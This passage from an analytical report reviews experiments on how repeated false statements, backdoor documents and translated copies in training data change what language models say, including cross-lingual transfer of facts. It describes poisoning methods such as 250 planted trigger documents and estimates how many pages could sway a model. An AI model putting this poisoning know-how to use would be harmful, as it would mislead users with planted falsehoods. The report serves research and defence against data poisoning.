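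The rate of false replies was above 55% at both 90% and 100%, but the average preference for the false answer rose from 4.5 to 7.3. At 90% the false answer was about 90 times as likely as the true one, and at 100% it was about 1,500 times as likely. Extra repetition can therefore keep strengthening a preference after most of the answers have changed. The preference varied widely between questions, and even at 100% the model still favoured the true answer on some of them.

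Churina and colleagues report that answers tended to flip suddenly after long stretches without change, and interpret this as a threshold beyond which the false version quickly takes over. A simpler explanation may be that the model's preference shifted steadily, since even a steady move from −5 to 5 changes the answer suddenly when it crosses zero.

Tian and Rizoiu's experiment on capital cities fits the simpler account. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on text that kept 465 true statements about each target country and added a varying number of false ones. With 500 false statements, the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases, and with 1,000 they preferred it in every case. At 500, however, the smaller model had only weak preferences on all of the facts. Where it still preferred the true capital, it did so by the narrow margin described earlier, and where it preferred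 the false one, the average preference per token was only 0.30. Most of the shift toward the false capitals had already happened by that point, and another 500 false statements were enough to reverse the remaining preferences.

In both experiments, the false answer became more likely than the true one at around the point where false statements were as common as true ones in the new text. As a rough benchmark for repetition in one language, if preference follows the odds, going from one English page to forty while the number of contradicting pages stays the same would add log 40, or about 3.7, to the preference for the claim. The true answer would still be 250 times as likely as the false one if ten thousand pages contradicted the claim, but the false answer would be four times as likely if only ten did.

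The benchmark is crude, partly because it leaves out what the model learned earlier and how strongly each new text changes the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two larger models that Tian and Rizoiu trained differently, 128 false statements per country were enough to flip every direct answer.

A strong preference on direct questions also did not fully carry over to other uses of the same claim. Tian and Rizoiu asked eight models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, then applied a fixed rule to the answers to pick one of eight cities. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

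When Tian and Rizoiu gave three of the trained models 2,048 further updates on text that did not mention the target countries, the number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The same number of updates on true statements restored the preference for the true capital in 163 of 165 comparisons. Chang and colleagues' invented facts had faded during ordinary training, but each had appeared at most ten times. Training on text that contradicts a heavily repeated claim seems to weaken it much more than further training alone.

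The main limitation of Churina and colleagues' experiment is that the training text contained only statements about the 52 test facts. A real developer would mix any false pages with billions of pages on other subjects. The percentages in the table are therefore better compared with the share of false statements among all the text on one question than with their share of a whole training dataset. In a data void, false statements can make up much of the text on a question even if the pages containing them are a tiny part of the dataset.

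Such narrow training also damages a model's general abilities. By the end, some of the models replied to a request for an explanation by repeating "5 × 6 = 25" over and over. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the 3-billion-weight model scored 0.529 before the training and between 0.37 and 0.41 on average after it. Churina and colleagues attribute the drop to the false statements, but a model of the same size lost about as much, 0.15 to 0.17, when they trained it on true statements alone. Tian and Rizoiu found the same pattern on a broad knowledge test. Their model's score fell 4.39 points after training on false capitals, only 0.31 points more than after training on true ones. Both experiments therefore measured the preferences of models that the training had partly damaged. A model in better condition might resist a false claim more, or might learn it more thoroughly.

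### English repetition, Russian questions

Churina and colleagues repeated the false statements only in English, but they also put the questions to their models in Russian, using translations by a trained native speaker. The English repetition made correct answers less common in Russian as well. The models increasingly gave the false answer when questioned in English, while in Russian more of their replies became ambiguous.

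One reading is that repeating a claim in English can make a model less confident of the truth in Russian without making it confident of the falsehood. A Russian translation of the claim could then change the model's answer more easily. However, the ambiguous category includes any reply that matches neither answer, and training on a narrow set of English statements may have made the models worse at Russian. The test also measured only the effect of English training on Russian answers. It did not add Russian copies to the English ones, as someone publishing translations would.

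### Why 250 documents is not the number to remember

A much-quoted figure from the backdoor experiment behind DFRLab's warning suggests that a small, fixed number of pages can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

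The backdoor did not work with 100 planted documents, but it worked reliably with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor's success depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

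More clean text did not dilute the effect because ordinary text does nothing to counter a backdoor. For a false claim about the capital of France, however, a larger training dataset contains more pages that name Paris, so proportionally more false pages should be needed to compete with them. The claim's effect would then depend mainly on the share of statements on the question that are false, as it seems to in the experiments with false facts.

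Cultramive is more like the backdoor trigger, since no other text mentions it, but 250 documents would still be a guess. A backdoor only has to respond to one exact string, whereas a model that has learned a claim should be able to answer questions worded in ways it has never seen. Allen-Zhu and Li's models couldn't do this even after hundreds of identical exposures. Souly and colleagues also measured success by how garbled the output became, a measure with no equivalent for belief, and their planted documents were long, averaging about 1,680 tokens.

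Experiments that planted claims or preferences used far more text. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents per claim, and the fewest exposures Graf and colleagues tested on their largest model was probably around 10,000. Neither group was looking for the minimum, so it could take far fewer pages to make a model confident of a new claim.

The backdoor experiments' finding about timing does carry over. When Souly and colleagues packed many planted documents into the same training batch, the model needed to see more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning depends on the number of separate adjustments to the weights as well as the number of documents. If forty copies of a claim were scattered through training, each would get its own adjustment, which would help the model learn the claim, but the model would also have the most time to forget between copies.

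### Frequency and judgements of truth

The training experiments measure which answer a model prefers, while other studies examine whether models treat common statements as true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) cites a growing body of research in which models carry an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones. The paper describes the "truth" in this signal as consistency with the majority of the training examples. On that account, the signal would mark a falsehood as true if it dominated the text on its subject. Artificially changing the signal pushes a model towards truthful answers, so the signal has some influence on what the model writes, although the model's output does not always match it.

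*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how familiar a statement is to a model by the probability of the words that complete it, and links this to how stable the model's belief is. But familiarity is a poor guide to truth. Across statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, true and false statements generally had the highest probabilities, followed by fictional statements and then artificially constructed ones.

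*On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct link to frequency but weaker evidence. The researchers took false claims about climate change that three models had correctly labelled as false and rewrote them in uncertain language, such as "may" or "it is believed". In about 25% of cases, the models stopped calling the statement false. Separately, the researchers asked each model to rate how often people say such things, from 1 to 100. Each extra point raised the odds that the model would not call the statement false by 2.5% to 7.1%, so ten extra points would roughly double the odds in the most sensitive model.

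The estimates explained little of the variation in two of the three models, and they are the models' guesses, not counts from the training data. The wording of the statements could also produce the correlation without any effect of frequency. When "It is believed that" was added to false claims, the models no longer labeled about half of them false. This is reasonable, because a statement about what people believe can be true even when the belief is wrong. A model may also rate such statements as common.

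The effect of repetition on truth judgements varies even when researchers control the repetition. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) repeated claims inside a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The repetition raised truth ratings in some models but not in others.

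## How much an exposure in one language counts in another

To find out what a translated copy adds, researchers need to know how often a model was trained on a claim in each language. This is practically impossible to count for claims already on the web. Gaber and colleagues solved the problem by using invented facts, which a model can only have learned from the texts the researchers inserted.

### The experiment

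Gaber and colleagues wrote 64 templates for things such as companies, podcasts and tools, and had a language model complete each one 32 times to produce the 2,048 facts. A second model translated the facts and respelled the invented names in the Arabic and Russian alphabets, so the respelled names shared no tokens with their English forms. Each fact had five questions in each language, each with four options. One question was whether the seasoning Arqous comes from the stalks of celery, carrots, parsley or spinach.

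The researchers then trained models from scratch on text that was half English and half Arabic or Russian. The smaller models had 360 million weights and were trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 7 billion weights and were trained on about 140 billion. The Arabic text was a machine translation of English web pages, but no page appeared in both languages.

They split the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for every combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in one language with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the other. One group never appeared at all, for example, and another appeared 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. To compare the two kinds of exposure, the researchers fitted this equation to the results:

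acc_A = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B

Here acc_A is the share of questions about a fact that the model answers correctly in language A, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in the two languages. The fit gives the starting accuracy α, the gain from each native exposure, β_A, and the gain from each foreign exposure, β_B. The cross-lingual equivalence score is the ratio of the two gains:

CL_eq = 100·β_B / β_A

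A score of 100% means a foreign exposure counts as much as a native one, and 0% means it doesn't count at all. Because the score is a ratio, a model doesn't score higher just by learning all facts faster.

In the small English–Arabic model, each English exposure raised accuracy on English questions by 0.049 percentage points, and each Arabic exposure raised it by 0.0003. An Arabic exposure therefore had 0.64% of the effect of an English one. The average of this score and the score for the opposite direction, from English to Arabic, was 0.9%. The same average was 1.9% for English and Russian at the same model size, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in the larger model.

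Adding Arabic text made the small model slightly better at predicting English text in general, but facts it had read in one language mostly did not transfer to the other. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* also found limited transfer, from English to Persian. *Cross-Lingual Transfer Does Not Implicitly Occur by Jointly Pretraining on Multilingual Data* (2025) withheld facts from the Hindi half of English–Hindi training text and found that training on both languages together did not by itself produce transfer.

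### How precise the scores are

The scores are low but very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so a foreign exposure could count for nothing or for about a fourteenth as much as a native one. Negative scores here reflect noise around zero, not harm from foreign copies. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of facts. Each score comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a somewhat different result.

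Gaber and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points, so the apparent benefit of size, a rise from 0.9% to 5.9%, could be partly or entirely noise.

A larger problem is that the equation describes a straight line, while learning follows a curve. In models trained on one language, accuracy rose from about 34% with no exposures to about 96% with 1,000, and most of the gain came in the first 300. The fitted line for the small English–Arabic model starts at 48.9%, which is far too high, and passes below the measured accuracy at 100 exposures. The researchers therefore also tried a curved version:

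acc_A = a·log(N_A + α·N_B + 1) + b

In this equation, α is the number of native exposures that one foreign exposure is worth, rather than the starting accuracy. The curve fitted the data much better than the line, explaining 92% of the variation in the larger English–Arabic model, compared with 58%. It also gave far lower scores, 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. On this measure, the larger model shared slightly less between languages than the small one.

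Both methods can be calculated correctly and still disagree this much. Foreign exposures help most when a fact has no native exposures, where the curve is steepest. Fitting a straight line compares that help with the average value of a native exposure over the whole range, including the part where they add little. If the curve with a score of 0.09% were exactly right, a straight line fitted to the same 16 groups would still give a score of about 3.6%. Much of the gap between 0.09% and 5.9% may therefore come from the choice of equation.

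Gaber and colleagues prefer the line because the three unknowns in the curve can compensate for one another, which makes α hard to estimate. That is a reasonable argument for using the line to compare training methods, which the two equations mostly rank in the same order, but a weaker one for using it to convert foreign copies into native ones, because the conversion depends on the actual value of α.

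The researchers repeated the main tests with facts about invented people who had common first names and surnames, to check whether the strange names had been the obstacle. The English–Arabic score was 1.3%. This set is less reliable because models answered about 60% of its questions correctly without having seen the facts.

### Why so little crosses

English and Arabic differ in alphabet, grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, and any of these differences could keep a model from applying a fact learned in one language to the other. Gaber and colleagues removed all the differences but one by training models on two copies of English. They gave every token a duplicate with a different number, and wrote half of the text in the original tokens and half in the duplicates. The two versions of "bicycle" were as different to the model as an English word and an Arabic one, although the two copies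 had the same grammar, word order and division into tokens.

The models transferred no measurable knowledge between the copies. The score was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one. It was −0.1% even when both copies contained the same documents, apart from the inserted facts.

A model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, that it learns during training. The embeddings of the two copies ended up in similar patterns, like two maps of one city drawn at different angles, and a single mathematical transformation could roughly line them up. But training had not lined them up, and the embeddings of matching tokens were almost unrelated.

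The researchers then forced the copies to share part of each embedding. The results changed abruptly:

| Share of each embedding in common | CL_eq between the two copies of English |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

Fully sharing a small set of frequent tokens also worked. When the copies shared only the 2% most frequent tokens, which made up half of the running text, the score was 59.9%. Sharing 0.1% of the tokens, which made up 11% of the text, had no effect.

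The shared tokens also had to mean the same thing in both copies. When the copies used the same tokens but the researchers scrambled which piece of text each token stood for, the score fell back to −2.6%.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, used the same method with up to eight copies of English and measured how well models predicted text. A model of 42 million weights trained on eight copies needed about five times as many steps to predict text as well as a model trained on one. The extra steps were unnecessary when matching tokens started with identical embeddings, so a shared solution existed, but ordinary training did not find it from a random start. Gaber and colleagues also tried identical starting embeddings and got a score of 78.6%, because the embeddings of matching tokens drifted apart during training.

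*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) found a similar pattern for grammar instead of facts. What a model learned about sentence structure in one language carried over to a second language when the two shared their vocabulary, but hardly at all when they shared none.

### Putting two languages into the same tokens

If separate tokens also stop facts from transferring between real languages, writing Arabic in English tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent from a large dictionary but kept the Arabic grammar and word order. One sentence became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". They respelled words missing from the dictionary in Latin letters, and added a number wherever two Arabic words had the same English equivalent, so that they could always recover the original text.

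| Languages and model size | Ordinary text | Words replaced by equivalents | Words replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360 million weights | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| English–Arabic, 7 billion weights | 5.9% | 12.5% | not tested |
| English–Russian, 360 million weights | 1.9% | 23.3% | 3.6% |

Random replacement helped little with either language, so here too the shared tokens had to have matching meanings to help much. Respelling Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%.

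The mapping clearly did better than ordinary text, by 11.7 percentage points in the small English–Arabic model (confidence interval 7.5 to 16.1). But even with the mapping, a foreign exposure counted for only about an eighth as much as a native one, averaged over the two directions. The two copies of English show that separate tokens are enough to keep facts separate, but removing those tokens does not bring real languages close to full sharing.

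Gaber and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from flaws in the mapping and the grammatical differences it leaves in place. One likely flaw is that the dictionary did not contain invented names, so a name such as Cultramive would still have been spelled differently in the two languages. But the score was no higher for the common personal names in the second set of facts (8.7%), so names are probably not the whole explanation.

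Less drastic methods failed. Replacing some words in ordinary documents with their translations scored at most 2.2%, and rewarding the model for processing parallel passages in similar ways scored at most 2.5%.

### Languages that share an alphabet

English shares many more tokens with French or German than with Arabic, so facts should transfer more easily between English and the two European languages. Gaber and colleagues did not measure transfer between natural languages with the same alphabet, but three other experiments suggest that the alphabet matters.

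In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained models of a billion weights on English and one other language. For facts that a model got right in both languages, they switched off the 100 neurons (internal units) that contributed most to the answer in one language and measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped in the other. They then calculated the ratio of this drop to the drop from switching off the neurons that contributed most in that other language, after subtracting the drop caused by switching off neurons for unrelated facts. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two drops were equal.

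The ratio was 0.34 to 0.56 for French and 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic, depending on how text was divided into tokens. German and French consistently had higher ratios than Arabic and Chinese. However, these ratios don't measure how much an exposure in one language counts in another, because the models had read about many of the facts in both languages. Also, a better division into tokens increased the overlap in neurons without making the second language more useful for predicting text.

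Von Rad and colleagues conclude that poor tokenization does not fully explain the gap between alphabets. This fits the results from the two copies of English better than it may seem to, because the researchers changed how many tokens each language had, but English and Arabic words had different tokens in every version.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of documents mentioning a fact could predict if a 7-billion-weight model would recall it. A simple cutoff on that number gave the right prediction for 72% to 84% of facts in languages with non-Latin alphabets, but for only 60% to 64% in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. The model knew many facts in those four languages that rarely appeared in text in the same language, probably because it had learned them in English. The counts are also less reliable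 for these languages, since "France" and "Paris" look the same in an English document and a French one.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also suggests that the difference in alphabet may help explain the weak transfer into Persian.

The highest figures come from Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*. They used questions and answers in English to teach pretrained models the birth dates, death dates and home cities of 400 invented people. They also showed the models the answers for half of the people in a second language, then tested whether the models could answer questions in that language about the other half.

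An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained until it answered at least 90% of the validation questions correctly. It then answered 47% correctly in French, 46% in Italian, 28% in Polish, 27% in Chinese and 15% in Japanese. Much of what it had learned did not transfer to these languages, but far more did than the scores of 1% to 6% would suggest.

The set-up made the task easier in several ways. The people had Polish names that stayed the same in every language, so the model could recognize them by their spelling. The answers were dates and Polish cities, and the examples in the second language showed the model how to use what it had learned in English. A planted claim about a brand or politician whose name keeps its spelling may have some of the same advantages. But results were hardly better in Polish than in Chinese, even though Polish uses the Latin alphabet, so the alphabet cannot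 be the only factor.

### From one foreign language to forty-six

Suppose that a claim appears 100 times in a model's training data in each of the 47 languages in which the Pravda network publishes. This is generous, because few pages survive crawling and filtering, and most stories probably do not appear in every language. For a question in any one of these languages, the model has had 100 native exposures and 46 × 100 = 4,600 foreign ones.

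At a score of 0.9%, the foreign exposures count as 4,600 × 0.009, or about 41 native ones. At 5.9%, they count as about 271. The table also shows the possible effect on confidence. It uses the rough benchmark from repetition in one language, where a model's preference for a claim rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures if the contradicting text stays the same.

| Score applied | Native exposures that 4,600 foreign ones equal | Gain in preference over the 100 native exposures alone |
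|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (curve, larger model) | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0.15% (curve, smaller model) | 7 | 0.07 |
| 0.9% (line, smaller model) | 41 | 0.35 |
| 5.9% (line, larger model) | 271 | 1.31 |
| 100% (foreign as good as native) | 4,600 | 3.85 |

A gain of 0.35 makes the claim about 1.4 times as likely relative to its rival, a gain of 1.31 makes it 3.7 times as likely, and full sharing would make it 47 times as likely. Publishing in 46 more languages could therefore have a noticeable effect at the highest measured score, but a publisher interested in only one language would get the same effect from 271 more exposures in that language.

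If all forty pages about Cultramive reached the training data, the 39 translations together would count for about a third of an English page at 0.9% each, or 2.3 English pages at 5.9% each.

These sums assume that the effects of different languages add up, which an experiment with two languages cannot show. A Dutch copy might add little once a model has been trained on a German one. The 46 languages would also have to share the model's capacity, whereas each language in the experiment made up half of the text.

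Adding more languages might also help a model connect them. Howe and Wingate trained models on different copies of English, with an extra objective that rewarded processing the same text similarly in each copy. Without this objective, the loss in performance from having multiple copies grew with the number of copies. The objective didn't reduce the loss with two copies, but it removed about 26% of it with four and over 80% with six or eight. They have no firm explanation for this, and they measured text prediction rather than knowledge of facts. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that what happens with two languages will happen with 47.

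The sums also apply the score for English and Arabic to every pair of languages. A few closely related languages could change the total considerably. If ten of the 46 languages had a score of 20% and the other 36 had 0.9%, the foreign exposures would be worth about 232 native ones, with 200 of those coming from the ten languages. The 20% is hypothetical, so a measurement for English and French or German would be very useful.

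### Confidence, contradicted claims and larger models

Gaber and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their scores could miss a rise in confidence. This is less of a problem for facts with no native exposures, because the four options should start out about equally likely, and even a modest shift towards the right one should change some answers. Each group had 640 questions per language, enough to reveal a large effect.

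The problem is worse for facts with 1,000 native exposures. The model already answers nearly all of those questions correctly, so accuracy has almost no room to rise, even if foreign copies make the model much more confident. The scoring program picks an answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, so the same test could also measure how strongly the model prefers one option over the others.

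The facts were also simple, and nothing in the training text contradicted them. An exposure in one language might count for a different amount in another when the claim is contradicted, since English repetition in Churina and colleagues' experiment weakened true answers in Russian without establishing the false ones.

Finally, the models were much smaller than those in most chatbots and were trained on far less text. Yandex's model, for example, was trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in general pretraining, about 125 times as many as the larger of the two model sizes here. Size alone may not help much. It made no real difference for the two copies of English. In the tests by Lasik and colleagues, a Llama model with 1 billion weights did better than one with 8 billion in Polish and Japanese, but worse in French and Italian.

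Later training may matter more. Lasik and colleagues also trained some models on translations and multilingual instructions, with an added objective that brought the two languages' internal representations closer together. This raised the 3-billion-weight Llama model's scores in Polish and Chinese by more than 70%. Chatbots that go through similar training may therefore share more between languages than the models Gaber and colleagues tested straight after pretraining.

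## Which facts cross between languages and why

Gaber and colleagues found scores of 1% to 6% in a difficult case, where the languages had different alphabets and shared no tokens, even in the invented names. Experiments under other conditions have found anything from almost no transfer to complete transfer. The differences between these experiments suggest which planted claims would gain most from translation.

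### Shared and separate representations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, and uses them to predict the next token. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a fact crosses between two languages only when its representations in those languages are similar.

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained very small models, with about 2 million weights, on two artificial languages. Each language was a set of sentence patterns made of random words, with gaps for a person and a city or year. "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" might become "Alice Brown hat Aust meet V from Wh Berlin". The two languages shared none of these random words, but people, cities and years were written the same way in both.

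Some facts appeared in both languages during training. The rest appeared in only one, and the researchers tested whether the models could complete them in the other. Every model got over 99% of the answers right in the language of the training text, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. One model got all the years right in the other language but not all the cities, so a model can share some kinds of facts between languages and keep others separate.

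Two of the models learned the same facts and differed only in how many of them appeared in both languages. The model with 30% of its facts in both languages eventually completed all the remaining facts correctly in the other language, but the model with 8% did not. For a time early in training, the 8% model's representations depended more on a sentence's language than on its meaning.

Blum and colleagues measure this separation with a language unification score. It compares the similarity of a fact's representations across languages with their similarity within one language:

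unification = average over facts of [similarity(fact in A, same fact in B) / similarity(fact in A, same fact in A with different wording)]

A score of 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than changing the wording. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. The correlation was 0.94 when the score was based on how each sentence would change the model's weights instead of on representations.

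These correlations don't prove that shared representations cause transfer, because having more facts in both languages could produce the shared representations as well as the transfer. The score is also close to 1 in an untrained model, which treats all sentences alike and has learned no facts. Experiments that changed the training text gave clearer evidence about causes.

### What keeps two languages apart

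Blum and colleagues propose that a model separates two languages if it learns to tell them apart before it learns the facts. Two properties of the training text make this more likely.

The first is that the language predicts the content. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so a model that doesn't yet know where anyone was born can guess better by using the language as a clue. To test this, the researchers started with training text in which fewer than 10% of the facts appeared in both languages, then added one of two equal-sized sets of new facts. One set made each city and year equally common in the two languages, and the other made the existing differences larger. Accuracy across languages was consistently higher with the balanced text, even when no fact appeared in both languages.

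The second is that the language is easy to recognise. When each word was a single token, almost any word was enough to identify the language. Splitting the text into single characters made the two languages harder to tell apart, and accuracy across languages rose. Writing one language in capitals made them easier to tell apart again, and accuracy fell.

Using more sentence patterns also helped, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

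Translated copies of a planted claim in principle make language a poorer clue to content, but one publisher's pages are too small a part of a training dataset to change this noticeably. The amount of parallel text already in the dataset is what matters. In the crawls from 2017 to 2020 described earlier, 9.4% of distinct English sentences had a match in some other language, and any one language would account for only part of that. The total is close to the 8% that was too little in Blum and colleagues' experiment. However, that experiment used two tiny artificial languages, so the amount of parallel text it required may be a poor guide to the amount required for real ones.

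### Facts removed from Persian text

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* used real languages and facts. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English so that the model would not forget what it knew.

If such a model answers a question correctly in Persian, its training data may have included the answer in Persian. The researchers therefore compiled SIFT, a set of 500 facts such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, and deleted every Persian sentence that named one of the subjects. They gave the model five possible answers for each fact and took the one to which it assigned the highest probability as its choice. The table shows how often that choice was correct in Persian.

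| Persian training text | Facts the model got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences deleted | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer deleted | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| All sentences with the subject deleted | 39.9% | 24.4% |

Random guessing would give 20%, but the model without any Persian training got 26.0% overall, which is a more realistic floor.

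With the subjects deleted, the model got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, and 24.4% of the others. If it could have guessed 24.4% of the answers anyway, about a fifth of its correct English answers carried over to Persian. This estimate is rough. With around 250 facts in each group, the gap of 15.5 percentage points could be off by about eight points either way.

Some facts may also be easier to guess in any language, which would produce a gap without any transfer. The researchers reply that the gap was only 3.4 points before the Persian training. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because a model that can't read Persian would do little better on easy Persian questions than on hard ones.

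Deleting a similar amount of text at random did no harm, so the loss of training text does not explain the drop from 59.7% to 39.9%. Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer had a smaller effect, probably because the model could still connect the subject in one sentence with the answer in the next. A filter that removed only the sentences stating a planted claim might therefore leave part of the claim behind.

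The results also depended on which wrong answers the test offered. The researchers had chosen plausible ones, such as other Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian. When they used random answers to similar questions instead, the 39.9% rose to 49.9%. For subjects connected with Iran and the Persian-speaking world, the figure rose from 25.0% to 55.2%. A model can match a Persian name with an Iranian city without knowing anything about the person. The 25.0% comes from only about 24 facts, but any test with easy options can make a guess look like a fact learned from another language.

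### How often the training text mentions a subject

In the same experiment, transfer depended heavily on how well the model knew the subject in English. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text, accuracy in Persian was close to the floor, even on facts the model got right in English, while for subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, it was 46% to 51%. Even for subjects with 1 million to 10 million English mentions, the model trained without Persian text about them got only 51% right, compared with 82% for the model trained on the full Persian text.

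Cultramive would be at the bottom of this range even if several hundred pages about it reached the training data. A famous politician would be near the top. However, the researchers counted mentions of the subject, not statements of the fact, so their results don't show whether a rare claim about a famous person crosses easily.

Liu and colleagues followed an ordinary training run without changing it, and also found that frequency mattered most. They tested saved versions of OLMo, a model trained mainly on English, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 1.7 trillion tokens, the chance of a correct answer correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of the number of training documents containing both the fact's subject and its answer. The correlation was already 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens.

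Part of this correlation reflects differences between languages, because facts in English had high counts and the model was also best at English. But the pattern held within individual languages too. In Russian, the model was right about nearly every fact with more than 1,000 documents.

Most of the rare facts that the model had apparently learned through English linked one named thing to another and had few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, the facts covered more kinds of relations, including citizenship. The answers were rarely spelled exactly as in English (14 of 373 in Turkish), but similar spellings, such as "Bulgaristan" for Bulgaria, may have helped.

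Some of these answers may be guesses, since 212 of the facts were about continents and there are only a few continents to choose from. The cutoff test described earlier, which seemed to predict recall better in languages with other alphabets, is also weaker evidence than it looks. It did well in Arabic mainly because the model got only 210 of the 1,197 facts right. Predicting a wrong answer every time would have been correct for 987 facts, and the best cutoff was correct for 988.

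The representations are better evidence of transfer. Rare facts that the model got right had representations closer to their English versions than rare facts it got wrong. But the representations of the facts it got wrong also moved closer to English during training, and accuracy on those facts did not improve. In a real model, similar representations may be necessary for transfer but are not sufficient.

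### Why parallel text helped in only one experiment

In Blum and colleagues' models, having some facts in both languages helped other facts cross between them. In the experiment with two copies of English, giving both copies the same documents did not help. This is odd if 30% parallel text is enough for complete transfer, because nearly 100% of the text in that experiment was parallel.

The most likely explanation is that Blum and colleagues' two artificial languages shared names, cities and years, while the two copies of English shared no tokens. If a model reads in both artificial languages that Alice Brown was born in Berlin, both sentences contain the same tokens for "Alice Brown" and end with the same token for "Berlin". The model can use the same link between person and city for both, which encourages it to treat the words in between as equivalent. In the two copies of English, even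 the name and city have different tokens, so the model can learn to predict each sentence without connecting it to the other.

The amount of token overlap fits this explanation. Names, cities and years make up about a third of the tokens in Blum and colleagues' sample sentences. When Gaber and colleagues let the two copies of English share tokens that made up a similar share of the text (29%), the cross-lingual equivalence score rose from −2.6% to 43.1%.

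That result also suggests that words other than names can connect two languages, since the shared tokens were the most frequent ones, which in English are mostly common words and punctuation. Shared tokens with scrambled meanings failed to help, as described earlier. This is evidence against the idea that overlap helps only by making the languages harder to tell apart, because scrambled tokens should do that too, at least for single tokens. In Blum and colleagues' character-based models, names and years still had matching meanings that could connect the two languages.

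An experiment with Arabic fits the explanation less well. Gaber and colleagues replaced only the Arabic words that had a direct single-token match in English. The shared tokens covered 47% of the English text and 35% of the Arabic, but the score was 1.6%. Sharing about a third of the text was therefore not enough for facts to cross between two real languages with different grammar, at least without parallel documents and with the invented names still spelled differently.

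The experiments also differ in their training data. Blum and colleagues trained models on a small set of facts about births and deaths, repeated up to 100 times, while Gaber and colleagues used ordinary web text. A direct test would use two copies of English that share only names and numbers, and compare training with and without parallel documents. Neither group did this, so shared names are a plausible explanation that still needs testing.

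### Named people in languages with the same alphabet

If the explanation is right, a claim about a named person should cross more easily between languages that spell the name the same way. Lasik and colleagues found fairly high transfer for people whose Polish names stayed the same, which fits this, but their set-up also made the task easier in other ways.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found a similar pattern in five much larger models. They used two sets of questions about local facts, such as those about a Serbian monastery, that the models had probably read in only one or a few languages. They estimated what affected accuracy, controlling for each model's ability, the difficulty of the questions from each source language, and how well each model read the question's language.

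Accuracy was 12.1 percentage points higher in one set and 13.3 points higher in the other when the question's language shared a script with the source language. Sharing a language family made no significant difference. More surprisingly, asking the question in the source language itself also made no significant difference after controlling for script.

The data can't show that exposure to a fact in German helps a model answer an English question as much as exposure in English does. Nobody counted how often the training text stated these facts in each language, and some may have appeared in several. There may also be a real difference that was not statistically significant. Rare names often have no settled spelling in another script, so some of the translated questions may have been harder to understand.

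Bandarkar and colleagues tested the role of names more directly by beginning the reasoning of three of the models with the original spelling of the main name in the question. This raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they matched. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of questions shrank from 6.6 points to 4.1 in one model and by about one point in the other two. Failing to recognise a respelled name therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

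For a claim about a politician, German or Spanish copies probably strengthen an English answer more than Arabic or Russian copies do. How much more is unknown, because these results are differences in accuracy and do not show how much each foreign-language copy adds.

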